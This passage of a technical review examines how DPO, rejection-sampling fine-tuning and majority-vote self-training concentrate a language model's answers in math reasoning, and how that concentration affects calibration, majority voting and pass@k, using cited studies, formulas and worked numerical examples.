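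## Why training on a model's own samples strengthens the answers it already gives

DPO acts directly only on the solutions in its training pairs. When a model writes those solutions itself, its answer distribution determines what the pairs contain, so its common solutions appear in many pairs and its rare ones may appear in none.

### Which questions and solutions get into the pairs

For a model that is right with probability $p$ and draws $K$ samples, the chance that a question gets both a right and a wrong solution, and so can supply a pair, is

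$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With ten samples, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is 99.8% at $p = 0.5$, 65% at $p = 0.9$ or 0.1, and 10% at $p = 0.99$ or 0.01. Losing questions that the model nearly always gets right does little harm. But the questions it nearly always gets wrong are lost too, including those where it gives the same wrong answer in almost every sample and a correction would be most useful.

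Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, sampled ten solutions from Qwen2.5-7B to each of about 8,300 medical exam questions. More than 500 questions got no correct solution, even though the exam is multiple-choice and a guess can be right. The easiest questions supplied most of the correct solutions, partly because the authors defined difficulty by the number of correct solutions. Even so, easy questions make up most of the training set unless a recipe limits the number of solutions per question.

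Similar gaps occur within a question. A solution with a probability of 0.01 is absent from 100 draws 37% of the time and from ten draws 90% of the time. A solution that the model does draw may still not be used in a pair. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) built at most five pairs per question in *DIVE*. If 90% of the correct solutions to a question use one method and 10% use another, five correct solutions picked at random all use the common method 59% of the time.

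*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the DPO loss, like the IPO loss, does not determine the probabilities of solutions missing from the samples. In a real network, the probability of an unsampled response still changes if the response resembles a sampled one. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one gained probability, while unrelated responses barely changed. By the same logic, a correct method unlike any of the sampled ones would gain little probability from training.

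### Self-training without a filter

Training a model on its own output does not have to make it more concentrated. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if supervised training uses exact samples from the model, the expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

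A model samples its common answers often, but only in proportion to the probabilities it already gives them, so training on the samples does not change those probabilities on average.

To see what breaks this balance, Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own unchecked answers to 3,000 trivia questions, with one answer per question in each round. Their standard recipe went over each answer twice and used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95% of the probability. They measured how much of the model's token entropy on its own answers survived each round:

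| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 0.795 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 0.856 |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 0.944 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1.003 |

With one pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat, as expected from the argument, although both exact-sampling results come from a single run. Most of the entropy loss came from the second pass, which pulls the model towards the one answer it drew. Top-p sampling caused the rest, and its effect grows as the model sharpens. At the start, the top token held at least 95% of the probability at 73% of steps, so the sampler always picked it there. After five rounds, this was true at 90% of steps. Under the standard recipe, accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%.

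Recipes for mathematics often reuse samples and truncate them, and many also sample at a low temperature. Qin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, and Wu and colleagues used 0.75, both with top-p at 0.95. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and each round of supervised training perfectly fits samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7, the first token's probability rises to 0.88 after one round, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three, without any information about which token is better. This effect applies to RFT and to recipes such as that of Qin and colleagues, which add a supervised loss on the chosen solutions to DPO.

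Filtering by correctness pulls in a different direction. If RFT uses exact samples and keeps only the correct ones, its expected first update raises the total probability of a correct answer. The first DPO update on randomly matched pairs does the same for the odds of a correct answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\right] = \nabla_\theta \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

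Here $c$ is the model's chance of being right on the question. Neither update raises an answer's probability just because it is dominant, and both lower the dominant answer's probability when it is wrong. Extra concentration on wrong answers must therefore have another cause, such as repeated passes over a fixed set of samples, low-temperature sampling, or the effect of training on other questions. Training on a model's own correct solutions does not always narrow its range of answers either, since RFT slightly widened it in the experiment by Rath and colleagues.

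### From known answers to new questions

Drawing more solutions per question gives the model more ways to reach the same answers, but no new questions. The MATH pairs that Hwang and colleagues built come from only a few thousand questions, and all the chosen solutions to a question end in the same answer. For these questions, giving the known answer more often is always right. But a new question has no known answer, so any general tendency to commit to one answer will strengthen whichever answer the model already gives most often.

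The best evidence that concentration spreads between questions comes from Song and colleagues. When every sample for a question is wrong, GRPO gives them all the same score, so the question contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL penalty. Answers to these unsolved questions still became less varied than the untrained model's, which would not happen if questions were independent. Song and colleagues attribute this to concentration on the solved questions and call it the transfer of diversity degradation. The same transfer could happen in DPO, where questions with only wrong samples supply no pairs, but the experiment did not include DPO.

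What exactly carries over is still conjecture. One possibility is a general sharpening of all the model's distributions. Suppose training made the probability of every solution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^a$, with $a$ slightly above 1. The gap on a pair would then be

$$\Delta = (a-1)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

This logarithm is positive whenever the chosen solution was already the more probable of the two. If its average over all pairs is positive, a little sharpening everywhere lowers the DPO loss without teaching the model any mathematics. On a new question, a wrong answer might have a probability of 0.5, the right answer 0.3 and a third answer 0.2. Sharpening with $a = 2$ changes these to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. In the test samples of Hwang and colleagues, the RFT model's most likely solutions were right somewhat more often than the rest. This suggests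 the average may be positive, but a proper check would calculate it on the training pairs.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence for general sharpening in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one MATH problem at a time for 100 epochs, without an answer key, and rewarded solutions whose tokens had high average log-probabilities. On six problems, the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, so training strengthened an error. Yet the model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Training on a wrong solution is unlikely to have taught the model how to solve them. A general increase in confidence would explain the change, because the most probable solutions to those two problems were usually right. However, the study tested only these two problems, and the model's answers to both had already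 changed from wrong to right when it was trained on them directly. Better formatting of the final answer could also have contributed.

Increased confidence can also do harm. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a vision-language model to read charts, using the model's own majority answers on five chart types as labels. On two chart types left out of training, its answers became more consistent but less accurate. Together, the two experiments support the view that confidence carries over whether it helps or harms accuracy, but both trained without true answers. When training uses an answer key, some real skill should carry over too, and no experiment described here separates the effects of skill and confidence for DPO.

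### Repeated rounds of sampling and training

Drawing new samples in each round keeps the training data up to date, and Kim and colleagues recommend it because it can move the data towards better responses. But any narrowing of the model's answers in one round also affects what the next round can learn from. If a wrong answer's share on a question grows from 80% to 95% and then to 99%, the chance that ten samples include a correct solution falls from at most 89% to at most 40% and then to at most 10%. Training with true labels counteracts the wrong answer as long as the question supplies pairs. If training on other questions strengthens the wrong answer by more than this, the question can stop supplying pairs just as the error becomes dominant.

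Something similar may explain another result from Song and colleagues. They counted how many training questions had received at least one correct answer since the start of GRPO training, and did the same for an equal number of samples from the untrained model. The count rose faster with GRPO at first but eventually fell behind the untrained model's.

In an early study of repeated DPO, first released in 2024, Wu and colleagues trained three open models for up to five rounds with SFT, DPO or an alternation of the two. Accuracy generally rose but levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. With DPO, Mistral-7B gained 9.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH. The two methods that included DPO did best when the model's accuracy after initial supervised training was above about 50%, and SFT did best when it was lower. The shortage of correct solutions to hard questions could explain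 this, though easy and hard benchmarks differ in many other ways.

The authors called their main finding "self-improvement reversal", because accuracy rose while variety and some other abilities declined. For Mistral-7B, they collected the test problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding and the first model did not. When they sampled the first model up to 64 times on these problems, it solved nearly all of them. They concluded that training had mostly improved the selection of answers the model could already produce. The test is lenient, because a model that is right only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 64 samples, and on the five-option benchmark they included, random guessing would almost always succeed. Raising a correct answer from a 5% probability to the most likely answer is also a substantial improvement for anyone who uses a single answer.

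They also trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH algebra problems. DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They interpreted this as a gain on simple problems that came with a loss on complex ones. But they measured the gap as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest level, so it can widen even when accuracy on the hardest level improves.

Qin and colleagues later ran six rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B. Accuracy rose by 10–12 points on GSM8K and 2–4 on MATH, and usually peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds. The share of questions with at least one correct solution among 50 samples stayed about the same. That share was around 97% on GSM8K but only about 60% on MATH, where it had plenty of room to rise. They describe repeated DPO as mainly re-ranking existing solutions.

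Under standard DPO, the variety of both right and wrong solutions fell from round to round, and it fell more with 50 samples per question than with ten:

| Standard DPO, best round | 10 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases in correct GSM8K solutions | 0.345 | 0.309 |
| Distinct phrases in wrong GSM8K solutions | 0.454 | 0.380 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Distinct phrases in correct MATH solutions | 0.647 | 0.612 |
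| Distinct phrases in wrong MATH solutions | 0.557 | 0.540 |
| MATH accuracy (%) | 17.6 | 18.6 |

This result is surprising because a larger pool of samples should contain more rare solutions. It may be that with 50 samples, more questions can supply the full five pairs, so each round includes more training. Picking solutions at random from the larger pool also favours the common types. When the authors deliberately picked varied solutions, the larger pool increased variety. All of these figures describe the text of the solutions, not the final answers, and the best round may differ between columns.

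Tu and colleagues found that accuracy had nearly stopped rising after three of their six DPO rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, and to 1.2 for the last round, to get more varied solutions. They report further gains, but the cause is uncertain because they had no run at constant temperature for comparison. In another experiment, they repeatedly updated a model that scores individual steps, using labels from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Over three rounds, the average greedy score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.7% to 65.8%, and majority voting over 64 samples rose from 66.3% to 70.3%. Repeated DPO can therefore improve the model's most common answers too, at least with help from a stronger model. Tu and colleagues still conclude that, for long training runs, DPO "lacks exploration and sustained improvement potential".

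### When the majority answer is the label

Some methods, such as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), train a model without an answer key. TTRL samples several solutions to a question, uses the most frequent answer as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the rest. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the label is wrong, correct solutions get no reward and the wrong answer becomes more common, which makes it more likely to be chosen as the label again. The most frequent answer is wrong much more often on harder questions.

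He and colleagues analyse this loop with the formula for the penalised optimum, giving the reward to the majority answer instead of the correct one. Each round that reaches this optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. In an invented example with $\beta = 1$, a wrong answer starts at 0.40, the right answer at 0.30, and the rest of the probability is scattered:

| Rounds | Majority label: wrong answer | Majority label: right answer | True label: wrong answer | True label: right answer |
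|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and each update makes at least a minimum amount of progress. Solutions that end in that answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of all other solutions converges to 0. The proof measures the KL penalty from the latest model in each round. A fixed reference would keep the majority answer's probability below 1. Qin and colleagues also reset the reference every round when they repeat DPO, so no penalty keeps the later models close to the first one.

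To test the theory, He and colleagues trained on four MATH problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. After 50 steps, the majority answers' shares had risen from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8%, and no majority had changed. In another test, they trained on 25 problems one at a time with the reward for high log-probabilities. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened whatever the model had preferred at the start.

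On larger datasets, accuracy first rose and then fell. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, once with majority labels and once with true ones, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority labels worked at least as well as true ones. Later, the model's samples agreed more and more while its accuracy declined. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and tried five rewards based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its samples. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) also reports an early gain and a severe late decline when a model was trained only on its consensus answers.

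The convergence theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. If every question converged to its initial majority answer, accuracy on the training questions would approach the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its accuracy on single samples. Yet in some runs the labels almost stopped matching the true answers, so the majority answers must have changed on many questions, contrary to the theorem's assumption. A plausible cause is interference between questions, which the theorem leaves out because it treats each question separately.

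The effect of dataset size supports the same conclusion. Training for 600 steps caused a collapse with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. Measured by KL divergence, the model also moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. When they trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, accuracy on two competition benchmarks still improved. A wrong label therefore does not necessarily harm performance on other questions, which depends more on whether the model's most probable answers to those questions are right.

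Collapse also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed within 200 steps, whereas a version trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with true labels. He and colleagues interpret the time to collapse as a measure of how well a model's initial confidence matches the correctness of its answers, although it could also reflect other strengths of the starting model.

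Greater agreement can accompany real improvement even without labels. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the average share of the majority answer rose from 0.68 to 0.81 on AMC, a set of competition problems. Majority-vote accuracy improved by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four hard benchmarks. Pass@32 rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 16.7 on AIME 2025, or three and five more problems out of 30. Sharpening each question separately cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one, so training on some questions must have helped the model answer others. The model trained on the test questions without their answers, so the result does not show how it would perform on unseen questions.

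### What true labels change

When the dominant answer to a training question is wrong but some samples are right, true labels break the feedback loop by rewarding the less common correct answer, as in the last two columns of the table above. When the dominant answer is right, true labels and majority labels agree, so training strengthens the same answer with either. This could explain why majority labels did so well early in the experiments by He and colleagues.

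If no sample is right, majority labels still strengthen the most common wrong answer. With an answer key, DPO has no correct solution to pair with a wrong one, and every sample gets the same reward in GRPO, so the key does no direct harm but cannot correct the error.

Neither kind of training provides a label for a new question, so the model's answers to it can change only through carry-over from other questions. An answer key makes better reasoning more likely to carry over, but a general increase in confidence can carry over too. Even if every training label is correct, the model can give a wrong answer to a new question more often than before.

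## Whether the dominant answer's share still shows how likely it is to be right

When a model answers a new question many times, the dominant answer's share of the samples can estimate how likely that answer is to be right. If the model is calibrated, dominant answers with 80% of the samples are right about 80% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident, and if they are right 95% of the time, it is underconfident. Greater concentration on one answer therefore does not by itself mean the model is overconfident, since it can correct a share that was too low.

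### Drawing the calibration curve

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. For each question they recorded the dominant answer's share and whether that answer matched the key. To draw a calibration curve from such data, one sorts the questions into bins by share and plots the fraction of right answers in each bin against the bin's average share. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from it:

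$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{Q_b}{Q}\,\left|r_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

Here $Q_b$ is the number of questions in bin $b$, $Q$ is the total, $r_b$ is the fraction of the bin's dominant answers that are right, and $\bar{s}_b$ is their average share. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version that replaces the fixed bins with a moving average.

An invented test of 500 questions shows how training could raise accuracy and spoil calibration together:

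| Share of dominant answer | Before: questions | Before: average share | Before: right | After: questions | After: average share | After: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 130 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 250 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The majority vote is right on 309 questions before training and 319 after, a gain of two percentage points. The average share rises much more, from 0.60 to 0.76, and the ECE grows from 1.8 to 11.8 points. The average share minus the vote's accuracy is −1.8 points before training and +11.8 after, so on average the share goes from slightly underestimating accuracy to overestimating it. Overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another in this difference.

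The curve depends on the sampling settings. Lowering the temperature usually raises the share without changing which answer is most common, so a model that is calibrated at a temperature of 1.0 can look overconfident at 0.7. Small samples also overstate the share.

The share can have a low ECE and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If every dominant answer held 60% of the samples and 60% of those answers were right, the ECE would be zero, but right and wrong answers would have the same share. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

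Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have had no training beyond the initial text prediction, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. They attribute this to text prediction penalising miscalibration. If a model gave its dominant answers a 70% share but was right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by making those answers less likely. To make this adjustment, the model needs some internal estimate of its answer distribution before it starts writing, which is harder to form when the answer depends on a long calculation.

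When the same base models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the dominant answer was almost always right but often led by only a small margin. Chat-trained models that reasoned step by step were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a harder set of competition-style problems. Extra concentration could therefore improve calibration on easy problems and worsen it on hard ones, even for the same model.

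### Share, token probability and stated confidence

"Confidence" can also mean the probability the model gives to the tokens of a single solution, either averaged over the text or measured at the final answer, or it can mean the model's reply when asked how sure it is or whether its answer is correct.

Token probability can be close to 1 even when the answer share is low. Suppose a model starts with one method in 60% of samples and another in 40%, and each method always leads to its own answer. The dominant answer has a share of 0.60, but once the model has followed either method, it gives that method's answer a probability of nearly 1. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Even in samples that disagreed with the dominant answer, the chosen option was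 typically at least 20.4 nats ahead of the next one, which corresponds to odds of more than 700 million to one.

Averaging token entropy over the whole solution is not necessarily a better measure. The solutions in that experiment were about 602 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer. Leaving out that token barely changed the average, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

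Whole-solution confidence can still help identify correct solutions. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways on the same mathematics problems, then let only the 10% most confident solutions vote. After GRPO, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 57.4% to 62.8%. After SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, it lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. They did not train a model with DPO.

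A model's stated confidence depends on when and how it is elicited. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence is better calibrated after the model has answered than before, with the largest improvement in mathematics. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports up to 19.5% higher confidence on GSM8K when an answer is presented as the model's own rather than the user's. Neither change affects how often the model gives the answer, so evidence about stated confidence cannot replace a calibration curve for the dominant answer's share.

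### Confidence before and after DPO

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the answer share itself, so theirs is the most direct comparison. They tested Mistral-7B, a version trained with SFT, and another trained with SFT and then DPO. When the models answered in a full sentence, the DPO version was clearly the worst calibrated. This fits their theory, since the DPO loss does not reward a model for matching its probabilities to its accuracy. But the DPO version is a Zephyr chat model, trained on general preference data rather than on right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

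Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed token probability through successive training stages. They tested Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a public checkpoint for each stage, on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column of the table follows from their counts:

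| Checkpoint | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Wrong among confident answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4.1 |
| After SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8.0 |
| After DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 11.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13.5 |

The paper stresses that confident errors grew tenfold from the base model to the DPO checkpoint. Confident correct answers also more than tripled, so the error rate among confident answers grew less than threefold. A three-token answer can pass the threshold with a total probability of only 0.86, so an error rate above 5% is not necessarily overconfidence. The rise in the error rate from stage to stage is better evidence of overconfidence, and about a third of that rise came with DPO.

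Many confident errors also persisted under repeated sampling. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers at temperature 0.7 to questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct had confidently answered wrong. The model repeated its wrong answer 68.4% of the time and gave the right one 7.1% of the time. They had selected these errors for their high token probability, so the rates do not apply to errors in general. The exact numbers may also be unreliable, because the paper's tables conflict. For base Mistral-7B, one table gives an overall accuracy of 52.3%, while another gives 28.5% and 45.1% on the two halves of the same test.

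For mathematics, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, GRPO and DPO from the same checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using seven tasks. On GSM8K the model first solved the problem and then judged whether its answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No":

| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | Average AUROC, seven tasks | Average ECE, seven tasks |
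|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 92.49 | 0.773 | 0.069 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 94.62 | 0.897 | 0.030 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 94.16 | 0.799 | 0.052 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 93.78 | 0.629 | 0.047 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) but also made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Xie and colleagues sorted the DPO model's GSM8K answers into ten equal groups by confidence, nine groups had an average confidence of 1.000. If a model's confidence is 1 for every answer, its ECE equals its error rate, so the ECE falls whenever accuracy rises, even though the confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

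The way the pairs were built limits what this result shows about training on a model's own right and wrong solutions. For GSM8K, the chosen text was a correct solution sampled from the model, but the rejected text was an empty string, so DPO never penalised a wrong solution. The training data also included the yes-or-no verdicts themselves, with the right verdict chosen and the wrong one rejected. The change in confidence may come mostly from these verdict pairs, since DPO keeps widening the gap between two verdicts when the label is certain. SFT also trained on the correct verdicts, so its good calibration does not show that SFT on solutions alone would calibrate the model well.

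Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, came closer to the relevant training data. They sampled solutions to 2,000 GSM8K training problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, making up to five attempts per problem to get both a right and a wrong one, and trained the same model on the pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. A separate run used pairs of right and wrong verdicts on candidate answers. At test time each model solved a problem and then checked its own answer:

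| Model | Test problems | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers flagged (%) | Right answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 350 | 83.1 | 67.8 | 13.4 |
| DPO on solutions | 350 | 86.6 | 44.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on verdicts | 250 | 83.6 | 46.3 | 4.3 |

The percentages correspond to 40 of 59 errors flagged before training, 21 of 47 after DPO on solutions, and 19 of 41 after DPO on verdicts. With so few errors, a rough 95% interval for the 23-point drop after DPO on solutions runs from about 5 to 42 points. Part of the drop could come from the higher accuracy. If training had fixed 12 of the 40 flagged errors and changed nothing else, the flagged share would have fallen to 28 of 47, or 60%, which would explain about eight of the 23 points.

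After DPO on solutions, the model made fewer errors overall, but the number that passed its own check rose from 19 to 26. The share of unflagged answers that were right fell only slightly, from about 93% to 91%. The model flagged both right and wrong answers less often than before.

Some of the rejected solutions may not have come from the model either. One pass over the data took about 119 steps of 16 pairs, or roughly 1,900 pairs. If the model is right 83% of the time, five attempts would include an error on at most about 60% of the 2,000 problems, or about 1,200. Unless many problems supplied several pairs, the remaining pairs must have used artificial wrong solutions. The paper's method supports this reading, because it gives extra weight to pairs with "real negatives". The experiment is the closest match to self-sampled preference training, but it measured verdicts rather than answer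 shares.

### When wrong answers coincide

A right answer that appears in a minority of the samples can win a majority vote only if the wrong samples are spread across different answers. If three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins when the five wrong ones split 2, 1, 1 and 1, but loses when they split 4 and 1.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the probability that two different wrong samples for a question have the same answer:

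$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. In the example, $C$ is 0.1 for the scattered errors and 0.6 for the concentrated ones. The index needs at least two wrong samples, so a study can average it only over questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

Althoubi used it to study reasoning at inference, not the effect of DPO. Qwen3 models have a setting that makes them write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Turning it on or off leaves the weights unchanged, so differences in training cannot explain the result. Althoubi drew eight samples per question from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter results were:

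| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Questions with under half the samples right, off (%) | Same, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8 | 17.0 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0 | 33.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4 | 15.0 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons across the two model sizes, by a median of 0.133. Reasoning also removed many errors, and those that remained may have been on questions where one mistake is especially tempting, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions where the model made at least two errors in both settings. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.124. On the mathematics benchmarks, however, the interval for each of these matched differences included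 zero. The evidence is that the differences all point in the same direction, but the nine comparisons are not fully independent because they come from only two models.

The gain in accuracy offset most of the harm to voting. Averaged over both model sizes, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, reasoning raised the smaller model's single-sample accuracy from 84.4% to 94.8% and its majority-vote accuracy from 89.4% to 96.4%. With and without reasoning, voting removed just under a third of the single-sample errors.

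On questions where only one to three of the eight samples were right, the vote did seem less accurate with reasoning. With the smaller model, the right answer won 13.0% of these votes without reasoning and 6.7% with it. There were too few such questions for a firm conclusion.

The share also remained a good predictor of which answers were right. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the share's AUROC was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. Adding other confidence signals did not help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of model, benchmark and weighting method, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. Li and colleagues' gain after GRPO does not contradict this, because they excluded most samples from the vote instead of weighting them differently.

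### Voting on hard questions

Bahuguna's main experiment concerns questions that a model usually gets wrong. It too measures finished models at inference and doesn't compare them before and after DPO. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 0.7. A majority vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

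Both results can be true because voting causes many modest losses and fewer large gains. Suppose the right answer has a share of 15% on one question, 25% on a second and 60% on a third, and is the most common answer only on the third. A single sample is right a third of the time on average. A vote over many samples is wrong on the first two questions and right on the third, so it is also right a third of the time. Voting hurts two of the three questions but leaves the average unchanged. The high rate of harm is therefore no reason to stop voting unless the affected questions can be identified in advance.

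The obvious signal is the share itself. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepted the leading answer among eight samples if it held at least 75% of them and otherwise took a vote over 64. The rule saved samples but did not improve accuracy, which was 36.8% for Qwen. The share was a poor guide because it was badly calibrated on these questions:

| Share of dominant answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: dominant answer right (%) | Llama: questions | Llama: dominant answer right (%) |
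|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9 | 79 | 30.4 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7 | 84 | 33.3 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5 | 35 | 28.6 |

The ECE would be about 16 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama even if every share in the upper two bins were at the bottom of its range and the lowest bin were perfectly calibrated. For Llama, an answer with at least three quarters of the samples was no more likely to be right than one with less than half. Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its samples may have agreed on plausible wrong options for most questions. Bahuguna proposes no mechanism for the failure and leaves it as an open problem.

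## How to tell overfitting from better reasoning

A calibration curve can show that a model's answers are more concentrated than its accuracy justifies, but it does not show what training changed. In the 20-sample example, the share of samples giving the most common answer doubled, which could mean that the model had learned to solve the question or that it was repeating a mistake more often. To tell these apart, researchers need several measurements on the same questions, before and after training.

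### Four changes that raise the share

Training can let a model solve questions that it almost never answered correctly before. Pass@1, maj@k and pass@k then all rise, even when $k$ is in the hundreds, and the wrong answers that used to dominate on these questions make up a smaller share of the model's samples.

Training can also make correct answers more reliable on questions the model already solved sometimes. Pass@1 rises, and maj@k rises too if some right answers become more common than wrong ones. Pass@k improves at small $k$ but barely changes at large $k$, because the starting model would also have found the answer with enough samples. Dominant wrong answers keep the same share of samples or lose some of it.

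Instead of reasoning better, a model may just give its old majority answer more often, whether that answer is right or wrong. Pass@1 then moves towards the starting model's maj@k, while maj@k stays about the same. Wrong majority answers make up a larger share of samples, and pass@k falls unless $k$ is very large.

In the worst case, wrong dominant answers gain share without a matching gain for right ones. Pass@1 then stays flat or falls, maj@k does not improve, and pass@k drops as right answers become rarer.

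A hypothetical test of 100 questions illustrates these changes with numbers. At the start, the model gives the right answer in 60% of its samples for each of 60 questions. For each of another 30, the most common answer is wrong and appears in 50% of samples, while the right answer appears in 20%. For each of the last 10, the most common answer is also wrong and appears in 50% of samples, but the right answer never appears.

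| | Average dominant share | pass@1 (%) | Majority vote, many samples (%) | pass@8 (%) | pass@100 (%) | Share of the initial wrong leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.56 | 42 | 60 | 85 | 90 | 0.50 |
| New questions solvable | 0.59 | 50 | 70 | 95 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers more reliable | 0.68 | 63 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.35 |
| Old majority given more often | 0.87 | 57 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 0.78 |
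| Wrong answers harden | 0.68 | 38 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 0.80 |

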